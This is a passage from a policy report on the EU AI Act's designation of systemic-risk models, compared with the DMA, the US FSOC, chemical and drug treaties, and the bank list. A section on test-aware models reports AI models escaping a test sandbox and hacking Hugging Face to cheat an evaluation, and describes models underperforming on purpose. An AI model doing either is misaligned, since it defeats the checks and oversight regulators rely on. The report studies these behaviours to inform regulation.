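(2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98) × 0.05 ≈ 0.5

An error of that size would not erase V3's lead of 0.8 over GPT-4o, but the Commission could conclude nothing from V3's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Larger errors are possible. In the 2025 trial, a fault in how the experts ran the tests spoiled the results for DeepSeek-R1, one of the models a regulator would most have wanted to measure. Results can also be too high if the test questions were in the model's training data. The Commission could guard against this by keeping some questions secret.

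#### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Tests for dangerous capabilities try to measure directly whether a model can help someone attack a power grid or culture a virus, which general benchmarks do not show. A test might, for example, ask the model to break into a simulated network. Such tests can identify a model that is average overall but dangerous in one field. In 2025, tests of offensive cyber skills were fairly mature, while those for large-scale manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage.

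A dangerous result doesn't automatically meet the legal standard, because Article 51(1)(b) requires equivalence with the most advanced models. The Commission would need to run the same test on several leading models. If they completed 70 per cent of the simulated attacks and the suspect model completed 65 per cent, the case for designation would be strong. If the suspect model completed 30 per cent, it might still help a criminal, but its provider could argue that it was not equivalent to the leaders. A list of dangerous tasks, which could be used to refuse exemptions, could therefore also be a separate ground for designation.

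#### Expert judgement

Experts can weigh kinds of evidence that no formula combines, such as a mediocre test score and reports that criminals are using the model successfully. They can also recognise when a test was badly run. But outsiders cannot repeat an expert's judgement the way they can repeat a test, and experts who rely on the provider's own documents may overlook the same things the provider did. Their opinion is most useful when they explain what they looked at and what result would have changed their minds.

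#### Whether the model is general-purpose

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so a provider might argue that its model is too narrow. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to assess generality. They divide general ability into four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They suggest measuring each domain with Annotated Demand Levels, a procedure that rates how much of each ability a test question requires, and then combining the results.

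The framework would help the Commission answer a developer's claim that a broad model was only a coding tool. But it would not show that the model posed a systemic risk, because thousands of small models can do a wide range of tasks without approaching the capabilities of frontier models.

#### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods become less reliable if a model can tell it is being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, they did this to cheat on the evaluation, which suggests that they had recognized the task as a test. A model that recognizes a test could instead do badly on purpose, for example if it had learned that high scores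 on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions.

Deliberate failure by a model affects exemptions more than designations. An exemption depends on a finding that the model cannot do something, and a model that holds back will produce that finding. A designation depends on a finding that the model can do it, and if a model breaks into a network under proper supervision, its provider cannot plausibly argue that it lacks the ability.

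Suppose that 100 models are below the compute figure and ten of them have a dangerous ability. A test correctly flags eight of the ten and wrongly flags one of the other 90, so eight of the nine flagged models deserve designation. If the detection rate halves because some models recognize that they are being tested, the test correctly flags four dangerous models and still wrongly flags one. The share of flagged models that deserve designation falls only slightly, from eight in nine to four in five, but the number of dangerous models that the test misses rises from two to six.

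The Commission can therefore still rely on a well-supported positive result, but it should not close a case because of a negative one. Positive results should also be checked for cheating, since a model that gained access to the answers may look more capable at the task than it is. Evaluators can read the record of how the model reached its answers, disguise some tests as ordinary work and compare the results with what customers report. If the Commission designates a model, its reasons should explain which of these checks the evaluators made, because the provider will probably challenge the test first.

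### How the scientific panel issues an alert

Only the scientific panel can issue a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90* text, it needs reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that the model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. This low standard suits experts who have not yet inspected the model. The alert must name a point of contact at the provider, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can add any other relevant information, including information it gathered itself.

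The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. Any members of the panel may start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
2. If they need information from the provider, the member leading the work can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request it, provided that at least a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.
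3. At least a simple majority of all members must approve the alert. With 60 members, that means 31 votes.
4. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. It can ask for more information, and the two weeks do not start until it has that information.
5. If it decides to act, it informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and can then use its powers to demand documents, evaluate the model or request changes. Otherwise it closes the alert.

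Because an alert needs a majority of all members, not voting has the same effect as voting against. The panel could avoid this with a "silence procedure", which the regulation allows it to include in its rules of procedure. A proposal would then pass unless enough members objected by a deadline. This would make alerts easier to issue, but a provider could more easily dismiss an alert that most experts had not actively supported.

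The two-week limit applies only to the AI Office's decision on whether to investigate. Neither Article 52 nor the regulation sets a deadline for designating the model, so by default the model stays outside the strict rules. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. To give the panel more influence, a drafter could require the authority to publish its reasons for closing an alert, or make the designation take effect unless the authority rejected it within a set period.

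The regulation also gives members little financial reason to look for unreported models. They are paid for leading or contributing to tasks the AI Office requests, so work on an alert they start themselves appears to be unpaid. Most have full-time jobs elsewhere, mainly in universities. Members may not work for any AI provider during their term, which protects their independence but cuts them off from the people who know most about unreleased models.

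### The state of enforcement

For the first ten months that the systemic-risk duties applied, nobody could issue a qualified alert because the panel had no members. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and announced the 60 experts it had chosen on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's page on the panel lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Yoshua Bengio as a member. Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo, who helped write the framework for identifying general-purpose models, are also members.

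The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026. By then the AI Office had taken its first enforcement actions, and the panel had contributed questions to the Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the breach had affected the EU and what they had changed afterwards. The experts were still deciding the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

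These first cases do not test the designation power, because both companies already have models above the compute figure. They do raise the question, posed in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Act's duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market. According to the Commission's guidelines, placing a model on the market can include using it internally in ways essential to a product or service for others, but a model that is only undergoing tests may not qualify. Designation would probably not help, since it changes a model's class and not whether its developer is a provider.

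The AI Office also has few people to look for unreported models. Stan puts its evaluation unit at 36 staff, who must assess the leading models, investigate incidents and consider designations. The unit could reduce the work by running quick benchmarks on every widely used model below the figure and examining only those that score close to the leading models. It would still miss models that developers keep private and those that perform badly on purpose.

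A web search in December 2026 found neither an announcement of a designation nor the public list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires. One search could have missed either, and the Act sets no deadline for the first list. The exception for trade secrets could justify leaving out a model's exact training compute, but hardly the name of a model already on sale. A public list would make designation easier because researchers and competitors could compare it with benchmark results and tell the AI Office which capable models were missing.

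## What earlier presumption and designation laws have shown

There is almost no public record of how the AI Act's powers to exempt and designate models have been used, but two older laws show how similar powers work. In 2023 the EU began to designate large technology platforms under a numerical presumption. In 2013 the United States began to designate large nonbank financial firms, but it used numerical thresholds only to choose which firms to examine. Most of the EU designations are still in force, while all four US designations have ended.

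### How the Digital Markets Act works

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, is meant to keep digital markets fair and open to new competitors. It places extra duties on "gatekeepers", which are companies that run an important "core platform service" such as a search engine, an app store or a social network. A gatekeeper may not, for example, favour its own products in search rankings. A company must meet three requirements to be a gatekeeper, and the law presumes each of them from figures:

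| Requirement | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway between businesses and users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
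| Entrenched and durable position | Both user figures met in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets the figures must notify the European Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains. Under Article 3(5), the company may argue in its notification that it "exceptionally" does not meet the underlying requirements. The Commission can reject the arguments at once if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption. If they do, it can open a market investigation, which it tries to finish within five months. The Commission's AI guidelines use the same "manifestly" test to decide whether to exempt a model.

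Article 3(8) of the EU's Digital Markets Act covers a company that meets the three requirements for a gatekeeper but not all the numerical thresholds. The Commission must investigate before designating the company and aims to finish within 12 months. It considers factors such as network effects, data advantages and how hard it is for users to leave.

### What the Commission decided

By February 2026 the Commission had decided on 35 services that met the figures and one that did not:

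| Outcome | Services | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption led to designation | 22 services of six companies in September 2023, and Booking.com in May 2024 | 23 |
| Commission accepted the rebuttal without an investigation | Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser, X Ads, TikTok Ads, Apple Ads, Apple Maps | 7 |
| Commission accepted the rebuttal after an investigation | iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising, the social network X | 5 |
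| Commission designated a service below the figures | iPadOS | 1 |

The Commission later removed Facebook Marketplace from the 24 designated services. That leaves 23 services and seven gatekeepers, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the law.

Rebuttals have succeeded for 12 of the 35 services, a high share for a procedure meant to be exceptional under the law. All five investigations ended in the company's favour. The Commission seems to have opened them only where the company already had a strong case, so the first 45 working days mattered most. The Commission rejected some rebuttals at that stage, including those for TikTok, Facebook Messenger and Facebook Marketplace, and the owners of all three went to court.

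The successful rebuttals show that a service can exceed a threshold by a wide margin and still avoid designation. Gmail had far more users than the law requires, but people can email each other across providers, so Gmail does not control access to its users. Apple Maps avoided designation because it was used relatively little in the EU.

There is much less evidence on designation below the figures. iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users, and its end users were close to the required 45 million and rising. Apple was already a gatekeeper, so the Commission knew the company well. All seven gatekeepers have at least one service that met the figures, so the Commission has never used Article 3(8) to bring in a new company. In November 2025 it opened investigations into two cloud services below the figures, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, but their owners were already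 gatekeepers too. These cases don't show whether an authority can find an unfamiliar firm with an unusually capable model.

### How strong a rebuttal must be

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, brought the first court case about the presumption. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022. ByteDance's EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, but its worldwide market value was above €75 billion. According to Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling*, ByteDance was the only gatekeeper that had not met the turnover threshold.

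ByteDance argued that its low turnover showed it had little impact on the EU market, and that most of its value came from its business in China. The General Court dismissed the case in *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024). The law lets the Commission rely on either turnover or market value, and a company cannot rebut the presumption simply by showing that it fell below the other threshold, because the presumption would then in effect require both.

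The judges also held that a company's evidence against the presumptions need not be numerical, but must relate directly to them. A company cannot argue about how to define the market, or claim that its conduct makes the market more efficient. The list of relevant evidence in the law's preamble is not exhaustive. If it were, a company could contest the presumption of a durable position only with the number of years it had met the thresholds, the same fact that created the presumption.

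ByteDance wanted the Commission to open an investigation whenever a company raised doubts about the presumption. The General Court set a higher standard, based on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". A company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question, but it need not disprove it conclusively. ByteDance's argument that it was challenging established firms did not meet that standard, partly because TikTok had quickly grown to about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram.

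ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. According to Courthouse News, ByteDance's lawyers warned at the May 2026 hearing that the presumptions were catching fast-growing challengers as well as entrenched firms. The Commission replied that TikTok's rapid growth was the reason to act early.

On 15 October Andrea Biondi, the Advocate General advising the court, recommended dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi kept the high standard but restated it as requiring arguments that are "genuinely compelling" and have no easily identifiable weaknesses. Biondi added that the Commission cannot reject arguments that meet this standard without first opening an investigation. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the court, which had not ruled when Schrepel wrote on 19 October.

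Schrepel objects that this standard has no basis in competition law, where the authority normally bears the burden of proof and a company can bring new evidence to court. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, also criticises the uneven standard of evidence. But a presumption is meant to be uneven, because it spares the authority from proving the same point for every large company. The limit on new evidence is harder to defend for AI. Article 52(2) of the AI Act also requires a provider to present its arguments "with its notification", often before training. If the courts read it as strictly as Biondi reads the DMA, a provider may be unable to rely on later test results.

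### What the Meta case added

An authority that relies on a presumption must still explain its decision. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the General Court upheld the designation of Messenger but annulled that of Marketplace, Facebook's service for buying and selling goods.

For Messenger, Meta argued that people communicated with businesses in many other ways. It cited a finding that 73 per cent of users had more than one messaging service, but the figure covered only Germany in 2021. Meta also gave no data on how much time people spent on each service. The judges refused to consider a document that Meta had not shown the Commission during the original procedure.

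The Commission had to count business users who sold on Marketplace through personal profiles, and it did so by counting "power sellers", people with many listings. On 31 July 2023, after notifying the Commission but before its decision, Meta limited users to 20 listings a month in each category. That was too few for anyone to count as a power seller, so by the Commission's own measure Marketplace no longer had any business users. In its decision, the Commission nevertheless described the limit as a future change and did not explain why Marketplace still qualified.

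Meta won this part of the case on 3 June 2026, almost three years after the designation. The Commission had already ended the designation in April 2025 because of further changes to the service, but Meta had to comply from March 2024 until then. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake if a developer changed its plans after filing, for example by cancelling the reasoning training that would have made the model advanced. To avoid this, the regulator would have to address the new plan as well as the compute estimate in the original notice.

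Apple also challenged the DMA in court. It lost in July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech* (2026), but could still appeal on points of law. Rivals can also challenge a decision to exempt a service, as Opera, which makes a competing browser, did in 2024 after the Commission exempted Microsoft's Edge.

### The American council and its four designations

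The US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, after a financial crisis in which the government rescued AIG, an insurance company. The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council, and its voting members include the heads of the federal financial regulators. The Council can place a non-bank financial firm under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, if it finds that the firm's distress or the nature of its activities could threaten the country's financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, must agree.

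In 2012 the Council adopted a process with three stages. The first was a numerical screen, which a firm met if it had at least $50 billion in assets and also met one of these tests:

- $30 billion in outstanding credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against the firm's failure to pay its debts
- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities
- $20 billion in debt
- assets of at least 15 times its equity
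- short-term debt of at least 10 per cent of its assets

Meeting the screen created no presumption against the firm. In the second stage, officials studied public information and material from other regulators. In the third, they requested detailed information from the firm, which could contest a proposed designation at a hearing. The numbers therefore served only as a first filter before closer examination, which is the role Heim and Koessler recommend for training compute.

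The Council designated AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential Financial that September and MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and on 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington set aside the designation for three reasons.

First, the Council had departed from its own guidance. In 2012 it had said it would consider how vulnerable a firm was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed distress and considered only the consequences. An American agency can change its policy, but it must acknowledge and explain the change, and Collyer found that the Council had done neither.

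Second, the Council had not shown that those consequences would be severe enough. It described how MetLife's failure could spread to other firms, but did not estimate their losses or assess whether they could absorb them. Third, it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case about power-plant regulation in which the Supreme Court held that a regulator could not ignore costs when deciding whether regulation was appropriate.

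### Removal and changing guidance

The government appealed, but dropped the case in January 2018 after a change of administration. The Council ended GE Capital's designation in June 2016, after the company had sold much of its business and greatly reduced its links to the rest of the financial system. It ended AIG's designation in September 2017 and Prudential's in October 2018. It has not designated another non-bank firm under this power since MetLife.

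GE Capital's release suggests that designation can work as intended, because the company became less dangerous and the Council then released it from the strict rules. The later removals resulted more from a change in the Council's views. AIG had also become smaller, but three members still voted against releasing it, and Prudential was still a very large insurer when it was released.

The Council's guidance changed along with its membership. In 2019, during the first Trump administration, the Council dropped the numerical screen and decided to look first at risky activities across the industry. It would turn to designating a single firm only later, after assessing how likely the firm was to fail and whether the benefits of designation outweighed the costs. In 2023, during the Biden administration, it removed those conditions but did not go on to designate any firm. Under Treasury Secretary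 Scott Bessent, the Council discussed non-bank designations again in July 2026.

### How long each route took

The main European and American routes took very different amounts of time:

| Case | What the authority had to decide | Start | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Whether to reject a rebuttal at once | Notification, 3 July 2023 | 5 September 2023 | 64 days |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising | Whether to accept a rebuttal after an investigation | Notification, 3 July 2023 | 12 February 2024 | 224 days |
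| iPadOS | Whether to designate a service below the figures | Investigation opened, 5 September 2023 | 29 April 2024 | 237 days |
| MetLife | Whether to designate a firm with no presumption | Third stage began, July 2013 | 18 December 2014 | About 17 months |

The presumption was by far the fastest route, but other factors contributed to the difference. The Council had to study the finances of a whole insurance group, and it had no deadline like the DMA's 45 working days. The two DMA routes are easier to compare because the same authority ran both. Designating iPadOS still took almost four times as long as designating TikTok, even though iPadOS was close to the numerical thresholds and belonged to a company the authority already knew.

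Litigation then took far longer than any of these decisions. The ByteDance appeal was still pending more than three years after designation, although the General Court had used an expedited procedure. In practice, the length of the appeal mattered less than whether the duties applied in the meantime. In February 2024 the court refused ByteDance's request to suspend its designation, so the company had to comply while it appealed. A drafter who wants a presumption to work quickly should ensure that filing a lawsuit does not automatically suspend the duties.

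The burden of proof also helps explain the results. The Council lost partly because it assumed things it had promised to examine or needed to prove. If Congress had presumed that firms above a certain size threatened financial stability, MetLife would have had to disprove the threat. An AI authority that designates a model below the compute threshold will be in much the same position as the Council, because no presumption will apply.

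Detailed guidance can help developers predict such a decision, but it also gives them more grounds to challenge it. EU courts, like American ones, can hold an authority to its published guidelines unless it justifies departing from them. The Commission's AI guidelines therefore give providers some protection without binding them.

Political reversal is easier where the law leaves the decision to officials. The Council could stop designating firms without a change in the statute if its members no longer favoured designation. Under the DMA, the Commission must designate a company that meets the figures and has no adequate rebuttal. It could still be lenient with rebuttals or reluctant to investigate companies below the figures, but it could not stop designating companies that meet them without openly disregarding the law. A compute presumption would be similarly hard to abandon, but use of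 the power to designate smaller models would depend much more on who held office.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Market power changes more slowly than AI capability. The DMA can wait for three years of user figures because a successful app store or social network usually lasts much longer than that. An AI model may be obsolete by then. If a developer sells a model for a year and the authority takes as long to designate it as it took to designate iPadOS, the strict rules will cover only the last four months or so. A decision as slow as the one on MetLife would come after the model had left the market.

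Designating a company or a long-lived service also remains useful for years. The Commission did not have to designate the App Store again whenever Apple updated it, but a new AI model may require a new decision even if it has the same developer. Drafters could reduce this problem by letting the regulator designate a developer's whole family of models, with a quick way to exempt the weaker ones.

A company's size is also easier to observe than a model's capabilities. Turnover, assets and market value appear in company accounts, and platforms count their users for commercial reasons. These measures can cause disputes, as happened over power sellers on Marketplace, but hiding 100 million users is much harder than hiding what an unreleased model can do.

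An AI authority has one advantage, which is that compute can be estimated in advance, while the DMA's figures describe past years. This early warning matters because mistakes may be harder to reverse with AI. If the Commission designates a platform too late, competitors lose business in the meantime but the platform can still change its practices, whereas a developer cannot recall weights it has already published.

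## How international bodies list items on expert advice

The European Commission and the American council each worked inside one legal system, with courts to settle disputes. A treaty has many member governments, and some of them will host what the experts want to restrict. Four international systems have dealt with this problem for years. The Stockholm Convention lists long-lived pollutants, the Rotterdam Convention lists hazardous chemicals in trade, and the UN drug conventions list drugs. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a forum of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, lists the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. Each system uses experts or a formula to identify candidates, and governments or their authorities decide which to list.

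### The Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which has 186 parties, aims to eliminate or restrict persistent organic pollutants. These chemicals break down slowly, build up in living things and travel far from where they are used. Any party can propose a chemical for listing. The proposal must address the screening criteria in Annex D, reproduced in *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention, 2020).

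| Property | Numerical test | Other evidence that can suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | Evidence that the chemical is persistent enough in some other way |
| Build-up in organisms | Concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water or, without such data, log Kow above 5 | High build-up in other species, high toxicity, or measurements in wildlife |
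| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, for a chemical that travels by air | Measurements far from the source |
| Harm | None | Evidence of harm, or toxicity data that point to possible harm |

Kow compares how much of a chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat, with how much dissolves in water. A log Kow of 5 means that 100,000 times as much dissolves in octanol as in water.

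Suppose a pesticide has a half-life of 75 days in water but reaches only 3,500 times the water's concentration in fish. It fails the numerical test for build-up, but it can still pass the screening if researchers find high levels of it in Arctic seals. The last column therefore serves the same purpose as designation in a hybrid trigger. This stage needs no equivalent of exemption, because a chemical that meets the numerical criteria only goes forward for study, and nobody has to stop making it yet.

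The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, 31 experts nominated by governments, does the studying:

1. It checks the proposal against Annex D.
2. It writes a risk profile and decides whether the chemical's long-range spread is likely to cause enough harm to justify global action. A lack of full scientific certainty is not a ground for stopping.
3. It evaluates possible controls, their costs and the alternatives to the chemical.
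4. It recommends whether the Conference of the Parties, where all member states sit, should consider a listing.

The committee seeks consensus and, failing that, decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If it rejects a proposal twice, the proposing state can take it to the conference, which can send it on to the next stage. The conference also seeks consensus first, but as a last resort three-quarters of the parties present and voting can list a chemical.

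#### The vote on pentachlorophenol

The conference first used that last resort in 2015, after India blocked a decision to list the wood preservative and pesticide pentachlorophenol (Council of the EU, 2015). The European Union had proposed the listing about four years earlier, and Switzerland called for the vote. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Toxic pesticide pentachlorophenol banned globally* reports 94 votes to 2 with eight abstentions, while the same outlet's *Triple Cops* reports 90 votes in favour. Abstentions do not count, so the majority was about 98 per cent either way. The listing still allowed the chemical's use on utility poles and cross-arms.

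India lost the vote but was not bound by the result. A party can reject a new listing by giving notice within a year. It can also declare when it joins the treaty that new listings will bind it only if it ratifies them, as India had done. If a state opts out in either way, the other parties treat it as a non-party for that chemical and may export the chemical there only under restrictions, such as a yearly certificate about how the state will use it.

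The right to opt out makes governments more willing to accept majority voting, but it also lets the state with the largest stake exempt itself. If 180 countries stop using a pollutant and one continues, the rest of the world still gains. But a decision to put strict duties on a single AI model would achieve almost nothing if the state that hosts its developer opted out.

#### Exemptions and mistakes

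The committee spent ten years reviewing short-chain chlorinated paraffins, which are common in industry, before it made its recommendation. Wide use also leads states to ask for exemptions. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), the parties agreed at the 2025 conference to eliminate the pesticide chlorpyrifos and two groups of industrial chemicals. Delegates added many exemptions that the review committee had not thought necessary, including one until 2041 for paint on ammunition. One delegate complained that these requests had bypassed the committee's review.

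The same conference had to correct an earlier listing. In 2023 the parties had agreed to eliminate UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight, after the airline industry assured the committee that it was already switching to alternatives. The assurance was wrong, and UV-328 later turned up in nearly 4,000 aircraft destined for more than 60 countries, at 8 or 9 grams per aircraft. Several states opted out of the whole listing so they could accept their planes, and in 2025 the conference amended it to allow the chemical's use in aircraft until the end of 2030. The committee relied on the chemical's users for information, much as an AI authority relies on developers. The airline industry had a strong reason to report the mistake because it made the rule too strict, but a developer would have no such reason if its wrong information had kept its model off a list.

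Two other provisions are relevant to the design of a compute figure. Parties that already assess new pesticides and industrial chemicals must regulate with the aim of preventing new ones that have the properties in Annex D, so the criteria have some effect nationally before any international listing. Three-quarters of the parties can list a chemical, but changing the numbers in Annex D requires consensus. That does little harm in chemistry, where a half-life of two months means the same thing in 2026 as it did in 2001. A compute figure under the same rule would be out of date within a few years, and a single government could block an update.

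### The Rotterdam Convention and chrysotile asbestos

The Rotterdam Convention requires much less of its 167 parties and does not ban the chemicals it lists. Each government receives information about a listed chemical and decides whether to accept imports, and exporting states must ensure that their companies comply with that decision.

A chemical normally becomes a candidate when countries in two different regions have banned or severely restricted it and notified the convention's secretariat. This screen counts national decisions rather than measuring the chemical. A severely hazardous pesticide formulation can also qualify if a developing country that has had problems with it proposes it. The Chemical Review Committee, another body of government-nominated experts, checks the submissions against the convention's criteria, drafts guidance and makes a recommendation.

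The conference can then add the chemical only by consensus, and parties cannot opt out of the listing. The Rotterdam Convention's May 2025 decision to list the pesticide carbosulfan, for example, took effect for all parties on 22 October.

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, shows what consensus can do. Builders in many developing countries use it in cement pipes and roofing, although it causes cancer. The expert committee recommended listing it, and in 2006 the conference agreed that it met the criteria. A few governments have kept it off the list ever since:

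| Conference | States reported as objecting |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe |
| 2025 | Six parties |

The 2011 names come from a UN spokesman quoted in Insurance Journal (2011), who mentioned "several countries" and may not have listed them all. The 2023 names come from Kazan-Allen's *UN Convention Defiled*, a campaigner's account. Kyrgyzstan is the only state on all three lists. Canada, once a major exporter, later dropped its opposition and banned asbestos at home, but the outcome did not change because other states still objected.

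A rough calculation shows how demanding consensus is in a large group. If each of n parties objects with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none objects is

(1 − p)^n

If each of 167 parties has a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that none objects is 0.99^167, or about 19 per cent. Under a three-quarters rule, the same proposal would almost certainly pass. Real objections are not independent, since they come mostly from states that make or use the chemical, but at least one state usually makes or uses any chemical worth listing.

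Attempts to change the rule have failed too. In 2017, according to the campaigning magazine Hazards, governments that supported the asbestos trade blocked a proposal to allow listing by a 75 per cent vote. In 2023 other parties proposed a separate annex for chemicals on which parties had not reached consensus, which would apply only to countries that ratified it. The proposal fell just short of the three-quarters vote it needed. At the 2025 conference Kazakhstan made the opposite kind of proposal, to drop an item from the agenda after three ordinary meetings without agreement. This would have let objectors turn a delay into a permanent rejection, but Kazakhstan withdrew it.

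#### Why governments object to a mild measure

Governments fight hard over a list meant for exchanging information, partly because other institutions attach consequences to it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats listed pesticides as highly hazardous, and a global framework on chemicals aims to end the use of highly hazardous pesticides in farming by 2035. Argentina argues that private certification bodies treat a listing as a ban, which keeps its farmers out of some markets. Observers replied that the main certifiers had classed the disputed chemicals as hazardous anyway. Brazil objects that the expert committee relies on national bans of poor quality.

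An international list of dangerous AI models could have the same problem. Even if the treaty required only incident reports, insurers might refuse to cover a listed model and governments might refuse to buy it. The host state would then resist the listing to avoid those consequences.

The 2025 conference considered ten candidates and listed two, carbosulfan and a concentrated form of the pesticide fenthion. The conference had agreed in 2015 that the fenthion product met the criteria. Countries that used these two pesticides had been blocking their listing. Producer countries account for nearly all the objections to the other eight, which include chrysotile and mercury. The next conference is tentatively scheduled for April 2027, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. By then, more than 20 years will have passed since the parties agreed that chrysotile met the criteria.

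On 4 May 2025, the parties to the Stockholm Convention agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos. Four days later, at the same gathering in Geneva, the parties to the Rotterdam Convention, most of them the same countries, could not agree even to share information about it when it is traded. Russia objected that chlorpyrifos did not meet the criteria. An objector under the Stockholm Convention knew that the others could outvote it, and it could ask for an exemption or opt out, whereas under the Rotterdam Convention it could only accept the listing or block it.

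### The UN drug conventions

Two UN treaties control most illegal drugs. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 covers opium, cocaine, cannabis and similar drugs. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers others, such as LSD, amphetamines and tranquillisers. Each has more than 180 parties and sorts drugs into several schedules, or lists, with different levels of control.

The World Health Organization's (WHO) Expert Committee on Drug Dependence assesses a substance, and the WHO makes a recommendation. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, made up of 53 states elected for limited terms, then votes. The experts use no numerical screen. For a new drug under the 1961 treaty, they consider mainly whether it is open to similar abuse and has similar ill effects to drugs already on the schedules. The AI Act also uses a relative test, comparing a model with the most advanced ones,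 but that benchmark rises as models improve, while the potency of scheduled drugs does not increase each year.

The two treaties give the Commission different amounts of freedom and require different majorities:

| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission may do | Accept or reject the WHO's recommendation | Also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors, and choose a different schedule |
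| Majority needed | More than half of the members voting yes or no | Two-thirds of all members, or 36 of 53 |
| Effect of an abstention | None | Same as a vote against |
| When a decision takes effect | When a party receives notice of it | 180 days after notice |
| Opt-out | None | Partial, in exceptional circumstances, with minimum controls still required |

Under both treaties a party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review a decision, and the Council can confirm, change or reverse it.

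#### The cannabis vote

In January 2019 the WHO recommended several changes to the control of cannabis. One was to remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV of the 1961 convention, which is reserved for drugs considered especially harmful and of little medical value. The Commission postponed the decision twice. On 2 December 2020 it accepted the Schedule IV recommendation by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention, and did not adopt the others. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so countries still had to limit it to medical and scientific purposes.

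The proposal passed with 27 votes, the smallest possible majority of the 52 members voting yes or no. If one supporter had voted no, the tie would have defeated it. Under the 1971 convention, 27 votes would have been nine too few. When a treaty's drafters expect close votes, the choice between these two majorities matters as much as the quality of the expert advice.

The vote also changed the rules for every party to the 1961 convention, although those 27 states made up only about one in seven parties. Governments accepted this partly because the change relaxed a control and any country can keep stricter laws. A similar vote to impose costly duties on one country's leading company would be much harder to enforce.

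The 22 months between recommendation and vote were unusual. The WHO committee normally meets each autumn, and the Commission votes the following March. In October 2024, for instance, the committee recommended controls on four nitazenes, a group of powerful synthetic opioids, and the Commission added them to Schedule I of the 1961 convention about five months later. No government had a large legal nitazene industry to defend. The 1961 convention also allows the Commission to require parties to apply Schedule I controls provisionally while the WHO is still studying a new substance. These controls last until the final decision, whereas a chemical awaiting a decision under the Rotterdam Convention remains unlisted.

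### The global list of important banks

The FSB's yearly list of global systemically important banks is the closest of the four to a hybrid trigger. It began in 2011, after governments rescued several large banks. Banks on the list must hold extra capital, which means funding more of their business with shareholders' money so that they can absorb larger losses.

The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main financial centres, designed the score. It has five categories, each worth 20 per cent, and 13 indicators:

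| Category | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures |
| Links with other financial firms | Claims on them; debts to them; securities issued |
| Difficulty of replacing the bank's services | Payments; assets held for clients; underwriting; trading volume |
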